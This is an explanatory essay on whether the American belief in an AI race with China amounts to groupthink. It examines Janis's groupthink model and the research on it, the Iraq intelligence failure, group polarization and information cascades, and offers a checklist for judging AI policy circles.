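# Groupthink and expert networks in the belief that the United States must race China to advanced AI

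## The belief that the United States must race China to advanced AI

Since about 2017, many people in American technology companies, research institutes and government have come to believe that the United States is in a race with China to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that it has to win. The belief crosses party lines. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the idea's effect on domestic regulation, quotes President Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he insisted that America and not China must lead the world in AI. It also quotes a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz spoke of having to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell of wanting to win against it. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its national AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with the sentence "The United States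 is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Its three signatories, including the investor David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, compare the contest with the space race and call winning it imperative.

Critics have called this agreement groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis used that word for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. Other people put the belief down to lobbying, and others again hold that it is simply what the evidence shows. It is hard to say who is right about "the AI race" as a whole, because the phrase covers several claims that need different evidence. The race consensus, to give the bundle a name, consists of five:

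1. China is a serious competitor in AI.
2. The Chinese government is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The United States should therefore speed up, deny China advanced chips, or both.
5. Slowing down means losing.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes Washington's strategy as resting on nearly the same chain of claims. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions much of what people conclude from it. This position is common, and someone who accepts claim 1 is easily mistaken for someone who accepts all five.

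### Terms, institutions and dates

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Brookings, the former White House official David Edelman said that no memo will go round when someone reaches AGI, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. Anyone who talks about reaching AGI first therefore needs to say what would count as reaching it.

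The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Several of them say their purpose is to create AGI, and they spend heavily to do so. In June 2026 Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Think tanks are research institutes that advise government, and two of them, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, have done much of the work on AI and China.

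Export controls are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They are effective because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power ("compute"), and the best chips come from the American company Nvidia and its suppliers in allied countries. Chan judges that the controls slow Chinese labs in the near term but also give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip supply.

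In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article hostile to the idea of a race, dates American fears of losing to that year. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip sales. In 2024 two widely read essays, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged democracies to reach powerful AI before China. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Action Plan followed in July. In September 2026 Amodei and several rival company heads called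 for slower development, which Trump refused. Two weeks later the American and Chinese governments agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### Who holds which claim

The labs, both American parties and most of the critics agree that China is a serious competitor (claim 1), but they disagree about how close it is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described China as second and well behind, while Edelman said that estimates of the American lead ranged from three months to eighteen. The size of the gap depends heavily on what is measured. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies hold a large lead in compute and should avoid squandering it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never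 moment for Washington*, the paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at four per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier in model quality, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to American computing that they use through data centres abroad. A few people doubt the stronger forms of claim 1. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, found critics who think the Cold War framing exaggerates what China can do.

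Far fewer people who study China accept claim 2, that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Its best-known advocates come from the labs. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner was more careful in 2024, predicting that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously. As evidence against the claim, Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. An essay in The Wire China calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want AGI, but a company's ambition is weak evidence about a government's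 programme. Chan calls the Chinese position "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials take the technology very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and schools.

Edelman also finds the race frame too simple, and he suspects that in the United States it mostly justifies policies after the fact. But he thinks racing is more deeply built into China's politics and economy than into America's. If he is right, there could be something like a race in chips, robots and industrial use even if claim 2 is false as stated and the state is not pursuing AGI.

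Most of the urgency comes from claim 3. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, so the long competition between two big economies could end with a permanent winner. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct this reasoning as the "dominance doctrine". In this account, AI systems first take over AI research, so that the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress and even a small lead grows by itself. The leader then uses those systems to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or missile defence good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It can then disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, shut down their AI programmes and keep its position indefinitely. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months might suffice.

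The start of this chain looks less speculative than it did in 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A rival might still catch up by copying methods or stealing a model, and the military step remains in dispute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The doctrine also assumes that the winner keeps control of what it has built. Some experts who expect equally rapid progress reject that assumption. They believe the first country to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) loses along with everyone else,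 a view Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine. Others expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that prevails over all others.

Transformer reports that some Biden officials believed Claim 3, especially after the release of ChatGPT. The Trump administration talks about winning at least as much but often means something else by it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and Sacks defined victory as the world running on American technology rather than China's. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), fits either meaning. Officials can therefore agree that America must win the race while disagreeing about what winning means.

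People who support one of the policies in claim 4 likewise do not always support the others. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. The administration wants to develop AI quickly, but its record on denying China chips is mixed. The Action Plan lists stricter enforcement of chip controls among its aims, yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Washington's decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The "therefore" in claim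 4 is also somewhat questionable. A sprint to AGI makes sense mainly if claim 3 holds, but someone who worries about ordinary military or surveillance uses of AI could support chip controls because of claim 1 alone.

Claim 5, that slowing down means losing, is used mostly in arguments about regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would let China take the lead. Whether the United States would lose anything by slowing down depends on how long the slowdown lasts compared with its lead, and on what China does in the meantime. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide more time without sacrificing the American lead. As Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, his essay combines this proposal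 with a request that Washington keep powerful chips from China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the lead far too short for the slowdown that safety requires, and would pause in order to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. Both Amodei and Lifland care about losing and take much of the rest of the argument for racing seriously, but they reject claim 5.

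### Groupthink, interest or good judgment

The charge of groupthink concerns how people came to agree. Critics who make it usually argue that a fairly small circle of officials, researchers and executives know one another, read the same few texts and have stopped asking seriously whether the race is real or worth running. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, runs a project to challenge groupthink in American foreign policy. It is modeled on the CIA's Red Cell, a unit the agency created after the September 11 attacks to avoid similar failures of analysis. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a paper by Klaassen and McDonald for that project, criticizes the idea of a winner-takes-all race for AI supremacy. Its publication in such a series shows that somebody thinks the assumption needs challenging, but is not evidence that the people who hold it fit Janis's description.

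A rival explanation is that those who profit from the belief have spread it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Evidence could help distinguish this explanation from groupthink, because members of Janis's groups sincerely believe what they agree on, while a lobbyist does not have to believe the claims they promote. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers. People who call for a slowdown are also suspected of self-interest. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for one, David Sacks answered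 that it smacked of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to protect established firms from newer rivals.

Finally, the belief may be correct, and people may agree because they have looked at the same facts. Anthropic bases its case on figures that anyone can publicly dispute, and many of its critics accept part of that case. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

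Bauschard's complaint suggests that a belief can be true and still untested, a point that the quarrel over labels tends to hide. A town council that approves a bridge without asking any engineer for the case against the design has no good reason for confidence, even if the bridge stands for a century. Washington could likewise be right that China is racing without anyone there having checked, and proof of groupthink there would not show that China is behind or that AGI confers no lasting advantage. The explanations for the belief are also compatible with one another. Shared evidence might account for claim 1, sincere but unexamined agreement for claim 3, and lobbying for much of claim 5. Evidence on claim 2 needs a date, because a China that is not racing today may feel compelled to start if it sees Americans acting on the belief that it is.

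A reader judging the charge of groupthink can start by checking whether these groups meet the conditions in Janis's model. The next step is to distinguish groupthink from shared evidence and from other processes that produce agreement, such as group polarization, in which like-minded people become more extreme after a discussion, and information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence. The reader can then trace the ties between people in labs, think tanks and government, the few essays and reports the arguments come from, and the funding. The agreement between AI safety advocates and China hawks, who favour confronting or containing China over engaging with it, needs separate treatment because the two camps started from different worries. It would also help to measure the penalties for dissenting on China in Washington, and to compare what China specialists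 and technologists say about Beijing's aims. The last steps are to choose a method for testing a consensus, find out whether anyone has applied one to this belief, and weigh what the evidence supports.

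## Checking a group against Janis's model of groupthink

In everyday use, groupthink means that people agree too readily. William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, according to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink*. Janis gave it a technical meaning in a 1971 magazine article and a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. He used it for a particular sequence of causes and effects inside a small group. Calling the race consensus groupthink in that sense is a claim that evidence could disprove, and testing it requires evidence of how a group reached its view as well as what the view is.

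### From a close-knit group to a fiasco

In April 1961, a CIA-backed brigade of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and failed within days. The men who approved the plan were among the most capable in American government, and President Kennedy asked afterwards how they could have been so stupid. Janis rejected stupidity as the explanation in *Groupthink*, an early draft of his 1971 article. He argued that members of a close group under stress agree in order to keep up one another's morale and self-esteem, at the expense of critical thinking.

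Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists the elements of the 1982 version. They form a chain of five links:

1. Antecedent conditions. The group is cohesive, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. It also has structural faults: little contact with outsiders, a leader with no habit of impartiality, no norms that require methodical procedures, and members who share a background and an ideology. The situation adds stress, either from an outside threat with little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or from low self-esteem after recent failures, an overly difficult task or a moral dilemma.
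2. Concurrence-seeking, the drive for agreement itself.
3. Eight symptoms. Members overestimate the group (an illusion of invulnerability, and a belief in its inherent morality). They close their minds (collective rationalization of warnings, and stereotypes of opponents). They also push towards uniformity (self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, direct pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information).
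4. Seven defects in the decision. The group surveys too few alternatives and too few objectives, fails to examine the risks of its preferred choice, does not reconsider the options it rejected, searches poorly for information, favours information that suits it, and makes no contingency plans.
5. A low probability of success.

Janis took most of his illustrations of the symptoms from the Bay of Pigs meetings. Kennedy's advisers assumed that they could hide American responsibility for the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak. They believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he was not clever enough to put down an uprising. All three beliefs were wrong, and no adviser had questioned the CIA's planners about them. Kennedy let the CIA's men rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking who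 shared it. He invited Senator William Fulbright to give his objections, then moved to the next item once Fulbright had finished.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then on the White House staff, had written a memorandum against the plan but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself bitterly for it. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter, because the President had made up his mind. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group. The group only appeared unanimous, since President Kennedy, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held widely differing assumptions about what they were approving. Janis took his example of rationalization from Vietnam. Officials expected six weeks of bombing to make Hanoi negotiate, and someone who asked what would happen if it did not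 was told that another four weeks would be enough.

In October 1962 essentially the same people dealt with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Janis counted this as a success. Kennedy had changed how the group worked, and Janis later turned many of those changes into recommendations. Because the membership hardly changed, any difference between the two decisions probably came from procedure and leadership.

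The contrast is only partial, however. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The advisers first agreed, quickly, that the situation needed a tough military response. They then carefully weighed which response to choose and settled on a naval blockade. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as its opposite. Critics of the race consensus allege much the same pattern in Washington, saying that officials argue hard over which chips to sell to China but seldom over whether there is a race to AGI at all.

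### How much of the list has to be present

In 1982 Janis wrote that a few very pronounced symptoms of groupthink could bring on all the bad consequences even if other symptoms were missing. By 1989 he had a stricter rule, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes: "it is necessary to see if practically all the symptoms were manifested". He also required the investigator to find the antecedent conditions and the defects in the decision.

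*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) compares at least three ways other researchers have read the model. On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when every antecedent is present. On the additive reading, it grows as antecedents accumulate. On the liberal reading, the result depends on the particular combination of antecedents a group faces. Turner and Pratkanis knew of no published study that supported either of the first two readings, and judged the third more consistent with the evidence. This is weak support for the liberal reading, because it rules out very little.

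The 1989 rule is the fairer standard for accusing a group of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller point out that belief in the rightness of a decision and pressure to reach consensus occur in many groups, including ones that decide well. A test that requires only two or three symptoms would therefore fit almost any committee.

### Which links survived testing

The theory is popular but has rarely been tested. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in its first twenty-five years. Park (1990), in *A Review of Research on Groupthink*, complained that the few existing studies covered only some of the variables and often measured them badly.

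Philip Tetlock and four colleagues made the most ambitious historical test in 1992. As Esser describes it, they took the seven decisions that Janis had analysed and three more that he had suspected of being groupthink. They coded how historical accounts described each group, using a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits, and compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making. All seven of Janis's cases matched his classification, and so did the decision of Neville Chamberlain's cabinet to appease Nazi Germany. The groupthink profile did not fit President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodia had seized, or President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran.

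Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of each causal link. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, which predicted the symptoms, which in turn predicted the defects. Cohesion and stress contributed little. Ten cases are few for a causal model, and the historians knew how each case had ended. Still, the comparison with several profiles is a much harder test than counting symptoms. The Iran rescue shows the difference, because an earlier, more casual analysis had found all eight symptoms in it. Rose lists eight case studies that looked only at symptoms. Five of them reported the full set, in decisions as different as a raid on a prison camp and the business strategy of Marks & Spencer.

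Cohesion has done worst in tests of the model, although Janis considered it indispensable. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers gave teams of students a crisis over school personnel to solve. Some teams were acquaintances and others were strangers, and she trained their leaders to be either open or domineering. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and brought up more of the available facts, but cohesion made no difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the reverse of the model's prediction. In *Groupthink* (1984), Callaway and Esser found some support for the model after they regrouped their teams by how cohesive the members said they felt. Close groups without good procedures tended to make the poorest decisions, and moderately close groups made the best. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994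 and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though there was some sign of harm in larger groups whose members simply liked each other.

The evidence on leadership is stronger. Several experiments besides Flowers's found that groups with directive leaders shared fewer facts or considered fewer options. Aldag and Fuller are unimpressed by this, with some reason, since a leader who pushes one answer and discourages discussion of others will almost by definition produce an incomplete survey of alternatives. Still, directive leadership is something an observer can look for. Evidence on procedures points the same way but is patchier, and threats that experimenters created in the laboratory rarely had any effect.

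It is also doubtful that the eight symptoms belong together. When researchers measured them with questionnaires, the answers fell into three or four clusters that only partly matched Janis's categories. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) measured six of the symptoms by asking 108 employees in 30 corporate teams about a crisis their team had faced in the past year. Pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship clustered together, and teams that reported more of them also reported more defective decision-making (a correlation of 0.44). Belief in the group's morality, the illusion of unanimity and the illusion of invulnerability formed a second cluster, and teams that reported more of these reported better performance (0.47). If this split holds, about half of the symptoms are poor warning signs, but Choi and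 Kim treat it as tentative because the employees rated their own teams and the second scale was unreliable.

One good study supports the last link, from a defective process to a bad outcome. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents handled between 1947 and 1973, and found that decisions made with a more defective process turned out worse for the United States. But few laboratory studies have produced the poor decisions that are supposed to be the hallmark of groupthink.

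Janis distinguished groupthink from silence out of fear. He thought that members absorb the group's norms and suppress their own doubts without deciding to. McCauley's reanalysis found such sincere acceptance in four of six groupthink decisions, but in the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members, including Schlesinger, went along in public without being persuaded. An investigator should therefore look for private doubt as well as sincere agreement. An official who doubts that China is racing to AGI but keeps quiet to protect his career is not a victim of groupthink as Janis first defined it, but he is behaving as those members did.

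### What the reviewers concluded

Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full model, since no study had tested all of it and none had produced results fully consistent with it. Esser reviewed largely the same studies and thought it was too early to judge the model. He counted ten well-documented cases of groupthink and five of vigilance, and agreed that cohesion in the sense of mutual liking predicts little while structural faults predict a good deal. They disagree mainly about how to interpret partial results. Aldag and Fuller take a missing symptom as evidence against the theory. Esser treats groupthink as a syndrome, which can be present without every symptom, and notes that some symptoms cannot arise in some settings, such as stereotyping of an enemy in a group that has none.

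Defenders also reply that students who meet for half an hour over an invented problem have no shared history and nothing at stake, so their behaviour may reveal little about a cabinet in a crisis. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued that experimenters had mostly measured friendship, when they should have measured whether members see themselves as a group. In their own 1992 experiment, close groups under threat made poor decisions, as predicted, but so did loose groups under no threat. The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart proposed two kinds of groupthink, one in which a frightened group avoids facing likely failure and another in which a confident group overrates an opportunity. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, and Aldag and Fuller's complaint about the loose reading applies to some of them.

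Later studies have not supported the full causal chain. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested all 24 of the model's variables in a role-play with 64 four-person groups. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that only two of Park's 23 predictions were confirmed, while seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. A 2002 study of 33 foreign-policy decisions by Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow was more favorable to Janis, but it again supported only the part about leadership, procedure and insulation. This leaves the more modest but useful claim that groups decide badly when they are closed to outsiders, when the leader announces the answer first, and when nobody has to follow a method.

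### Iraq, and groups that never met

Janis restricted his theory to settings where "small, cohesive groups make the decisions". The people who believe the United States must race China work in competing companies, think tanks, Congress and successive administrations, and many have never met, so they don't fit that description. The best-known attempt to apply the term "groupthink" to such a dispersed network concerned Iraq.

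In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment, which held that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. No such arsenal turned up after the invasion of 2003. Senate Intelligence Committee staff interviewed more than 200 people for the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Its third conclusion, reported by CNN (2004), was that the agencies had suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme. The committee called this a "group think" dynamic. It concluded that the presumption had led analysts, intelligence collectors and their managers to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and to play down evidence against it, and that nobody had used the formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions.

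The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, replied that the finding, taken literally, "is simply incorrect". Groupthink needs a tightly knit group whose members draw comfort from one another's approval. Individuals working in relative isolation did much of the work on Iraq, and many of the groups that did exist were large and had changing membership. Jervis accepted that the senators were using the word colloquially, to mean general pressure to conform, and that there was much truth in the charge in that sense. Once everyone believed Iraq had the weapons, few people had an incentive to challenge the belief, and each person was more confident in it because all the others held it.

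But Jervis thought even the looser charge needed more proof than the committee had given. Analysts argued openly about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme, and about what its drones were for. People often agree because they have good reasons, and agreement among several careful colleagues is itself some reason to believe a claim. Jervis suspected that successful judgments show as much consensus as failed ones. To prove the charge, someone would have to separate justified from unjustified conformity, and he thought nobody had yet done that for Iraq.

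Jervis still faulted the agencies for stating their conclusions with too much certainty and for offering no general alternative explanation of Saddam Hussein's behaviour. No red team (a separate group assigned to challenge a judgment) tested the prevailing view. But he doubted that an alternative would have changed the estimate, because opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world had not thought of the true explanation either.

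The story also involves a small group in the White House. A blog, Current Events and the Psychology of Politics (2008), argues that decision-making there suffered from time pressure, a tendency to seek concurrence about the weapons, and directive leadership, all of which it lists as causes of groupthink. Janis's model does at least apply to this kind of group. Under his 1989 rule, three items would justify a closer look at the meetings but would not establish that groupthink occurred.

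The AI debate looks much more like the intelligence agencies of 2002 than like Kennedy's cabinet room. Its participants argue in public, as they have over selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but such arguments can leave the underlying premise unchallenged, as the one about aluminium tubes did. Rose cites proposals to extend the theory to large groups and whole academic disciplines, which would cover this case. But extending it that far removes its defining mechanism, which is people in a room sparing one another's feelings. Other processes, such as information cascades, better explain agreement among strangers.

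### A checklist for AI policy circles

An investigator should therefore begin by naming a group. Candidates include the leadership of a single frontier lab, the officials who designed the chip controls of October 2022, Eric Schmidt's commission, and the drafters of the 2025 Action Plan. A finding about one of these groups does not apply to the others, still less to everyone who says that America must win.

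| Element | What would count as evidence | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| An actual group | Named members who met regularly and took a decision together | The same opinion in many places |
| Insulation and similarity | Attendance lists and drafts with no China specialist or known sceptic | Members who know each other socially |
| A directive leader | Accounts of a chair who gave the answer before discussion began | A president's speech about winning |
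| No methodical procedure | Working papers that never set out or cost an alternative to racing | A short public strategy that omits the alternatives |
| Self-censorship, pressure, mindguards | Several members' own accounts of doubts they withheld or memos that someone blocked | An outsider's complaint that nobody listened |
| Rationalization | A forecast that failed, followed by new reasons for the same policy | Keeping a policy after answering its critics |
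| Stereotypes of the opponent | Private assessments of Beijing's aims that nobody checked | Hostile public rhetoric |
| Defects in the decision | No plan for the case in which China is not racing, or the controls fail | A bad result |

The rows on insulation, leadership and procedure should count most, because those antecedents have the best support from tests of the model. Among the symptoms, pressure, self-censorship and rationalization are stronger signs of groupthink than confidence or moral certainty, if Choi and Kim are right. Public language about China is a particularly weak sign, partly because politicians say things to voters that they would not say in a meeting. In a 1979 study, Tetlock also found that leaders' public statements in Janis's groupthink cases were more simplistic and more flattering to their own side, but not significantly more hostile to their opponents.

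Most of the list is hard to check from outside the group. As Esser notes, many of the symptoms are private beliefs or acts, best measured by asking each member about their own conduct. Janis could write about the Bay of Pigs in such detail because Schlesinger had published a memoir. For AI policy, the comparable material would be interviews, internal emails, drafts and testimony. Until more of it is available, there won't be enough evidence to judge whether many of these groups fit Janis's model.

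Checking for rationalization requires dated forecasts. Suppose an official predicted in 2022 that chip controls would keep Chinese labs far behind, then argued after DeepSeek released R1 that the model's success showed the need for tighter controls. That could be rationalization of the kind Janis saw in decisions about Vietnam, or a sensible response to a loophole. Telling which requires knowing what the official had said beforehand would count as failure.

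Hindsight distorts judgments about whether a group fits the model. Aldag and Fuller cite experimental evidence that people who know an outcome was bad infer that the process was bad too, and they object that most groupthink research begins with a disaster and works backwards. Process and outcome are only loosely linked. The advisers in the Mayaguez and Iran cases showed more signs of vigilance than of groupthink, yet both outcomes were embarrassing. The Senate committee's staff tried to set aside what they had learned after the war until they had finished with the pre-war material. Jervis thought the committee had still failed to escape hindsight, and he proposed asking whether anyone would have written the same report if the weapons had been there.

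The AI race has no outcome yet, but an imagined one can have the same effect. People who are sure that the race will end in catastrophe, or that Beijing never entered it, already regard the policy as a fiasco and will tend to find symptoms of groupthink in ordinary meetings. They can reverse Jervis's question and ask whether the same meetings would still look badly run if it turned out that China had been secretly pursuing AGI since 2017. It would also help to check how many of the symptoms appear in a decision by the same officials that most people now think was sound.

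## Telling groupthink apart from polarization, cascades and shared evidence

Most believers in the race consensus have never met as a group, so Janis's model of groupthink can explain at most part of their agreement. Like-minded people may have talked one another into a stronger view than they started with. They may have copied whoever spoke first, or kept quiet about doubts they thought nobody shared. They may also have read the same sound evidence. Any of these could produce the same speeches about winning. Telling them apart requires data on what people privately thought, when they came to think it, and what they did when the facts changed.

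### Like-minded people in discussion

Research on group polarization began with Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner gave male management students dilemmas, such as whether someone should leave a secure job for a new company, and asked how good the odds of success had to be before they would recommend the risky option. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, reports that 12 of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their members had before the discussion, and that the members' private opinions moved the same way. A 1962 follow-up, *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, found that private answers shifted as much as the group's and had not shifted back two to six weeks later.

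Discussion can make groups more cautious as well as bolder, as it did on the questions of whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depends on which way the members already lean, and groups that start with more extreme views tend to shift further.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to political attitudes. They studied French students who already somewhat liked President de Gaulle and somewhat disliked Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes.

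Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. One is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose five officials each know a different good reason to fear Chinese AI. After they talk, all of them know five reasons, and nobody has mentioned a reason for calm. The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they are at least as committed as their colleagues to whatever the group values, so when they learn where the others stand, some of them adopt more extreme positions. Seeing other people's positions without discussion produces about half the usual shift, though Sunstein points out that those positions may also serve as information. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate and that arguments have the larger effect.

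*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students that tested whether social comparison or the exchange of arguments better explains polarization. The researchers put people from opposite sides of an issue in the same group. Social comparison should push the two camps further apart, whereas exchanging arguments should bring them closer together. They moved much closer together, though less so on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments already. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that repetition also contributes to polarization. People who stated their opinion more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members took up one another's arguments. Someone who makes the same case about China at one panel after another may therefore become more certain of it without learning anything new.

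Unlike groupthink, polarization can occur without a close-knit group, a crisis or anyone suppressing doubts. It also differs from plain conformity, which would pull members towards the average of their opening positions, because a polarized group ends up beyond that average.

It is easy to apply the label "polarization" too freely. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects that both explanations predict polarization whenever like-minded people discuss a matter of judgment, however their opinions were distributed at the start. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) adds that the theory has never made clear how the two causes interact with pressure towards consensus, which an investigator would want to separate from them. Showing that a workshop on AI and China polarized its participants would require their anonymous opinions from before and after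 it. Without the earlier opinions, an investigator couldn't tell people whose views grew stronger at the workshop from people who arrived with strong views.

Some of the five claims in the race consensus are more susceptible to this process than others. Sunstein notes that a group usually moves towards the right answer to a factual question if one member knows it, and that people shift least on views they have thought about at length. A member may well know how many chips Huawei makes, but nobody knows whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so discussion can shift a group's view of that claim a long way without anyone being able to correct it.

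### Following the people ahead

Agreement can also spread without discussion. Suppose a journal's referee learns that another journal has rejected the paper she is reviewing. She reasonably takes this as a bad sign and leans towards rejecting it too. A third referee, who hears of two rejections, leans further towards rejection, although the second rejection may have rested mostly on the first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses this example to introduce its model.

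In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, and adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person gets a private signal that is more often right than wrong, say two times in three. Each also sees what the earlier people chose, but not their signals.

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can infer that signal from the first person's choice. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin.
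3. If the first two people chose alike, the third copies them whatever their own signal. The first choice certainly reflected a signal and the second probably did, so together they outweigh one contrary signal.
4. The third choice therefore tells the fourth person nothing new. The fourth is in the same position as the third and copies too, as does everyone afterwards. This is the cascade.
5. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

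The chance of a wrong cascade can be calculated from the first two people's signals and choices. Both signals are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases the signals conflict, and the second person chooses by coin toss. Half of the time the second person copies the first, which adds 1/9 to the chance of a right cascade and 1/9 to the chance of a wrong one. After two people, the chance of a right cascade is 5/9, the chance of a wrong one is 2/9, and the chance that none has started is 2/9. If none has started, the next two people face the same odds. The ratio of right to wrong cascades therefore stays at five to two, and the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

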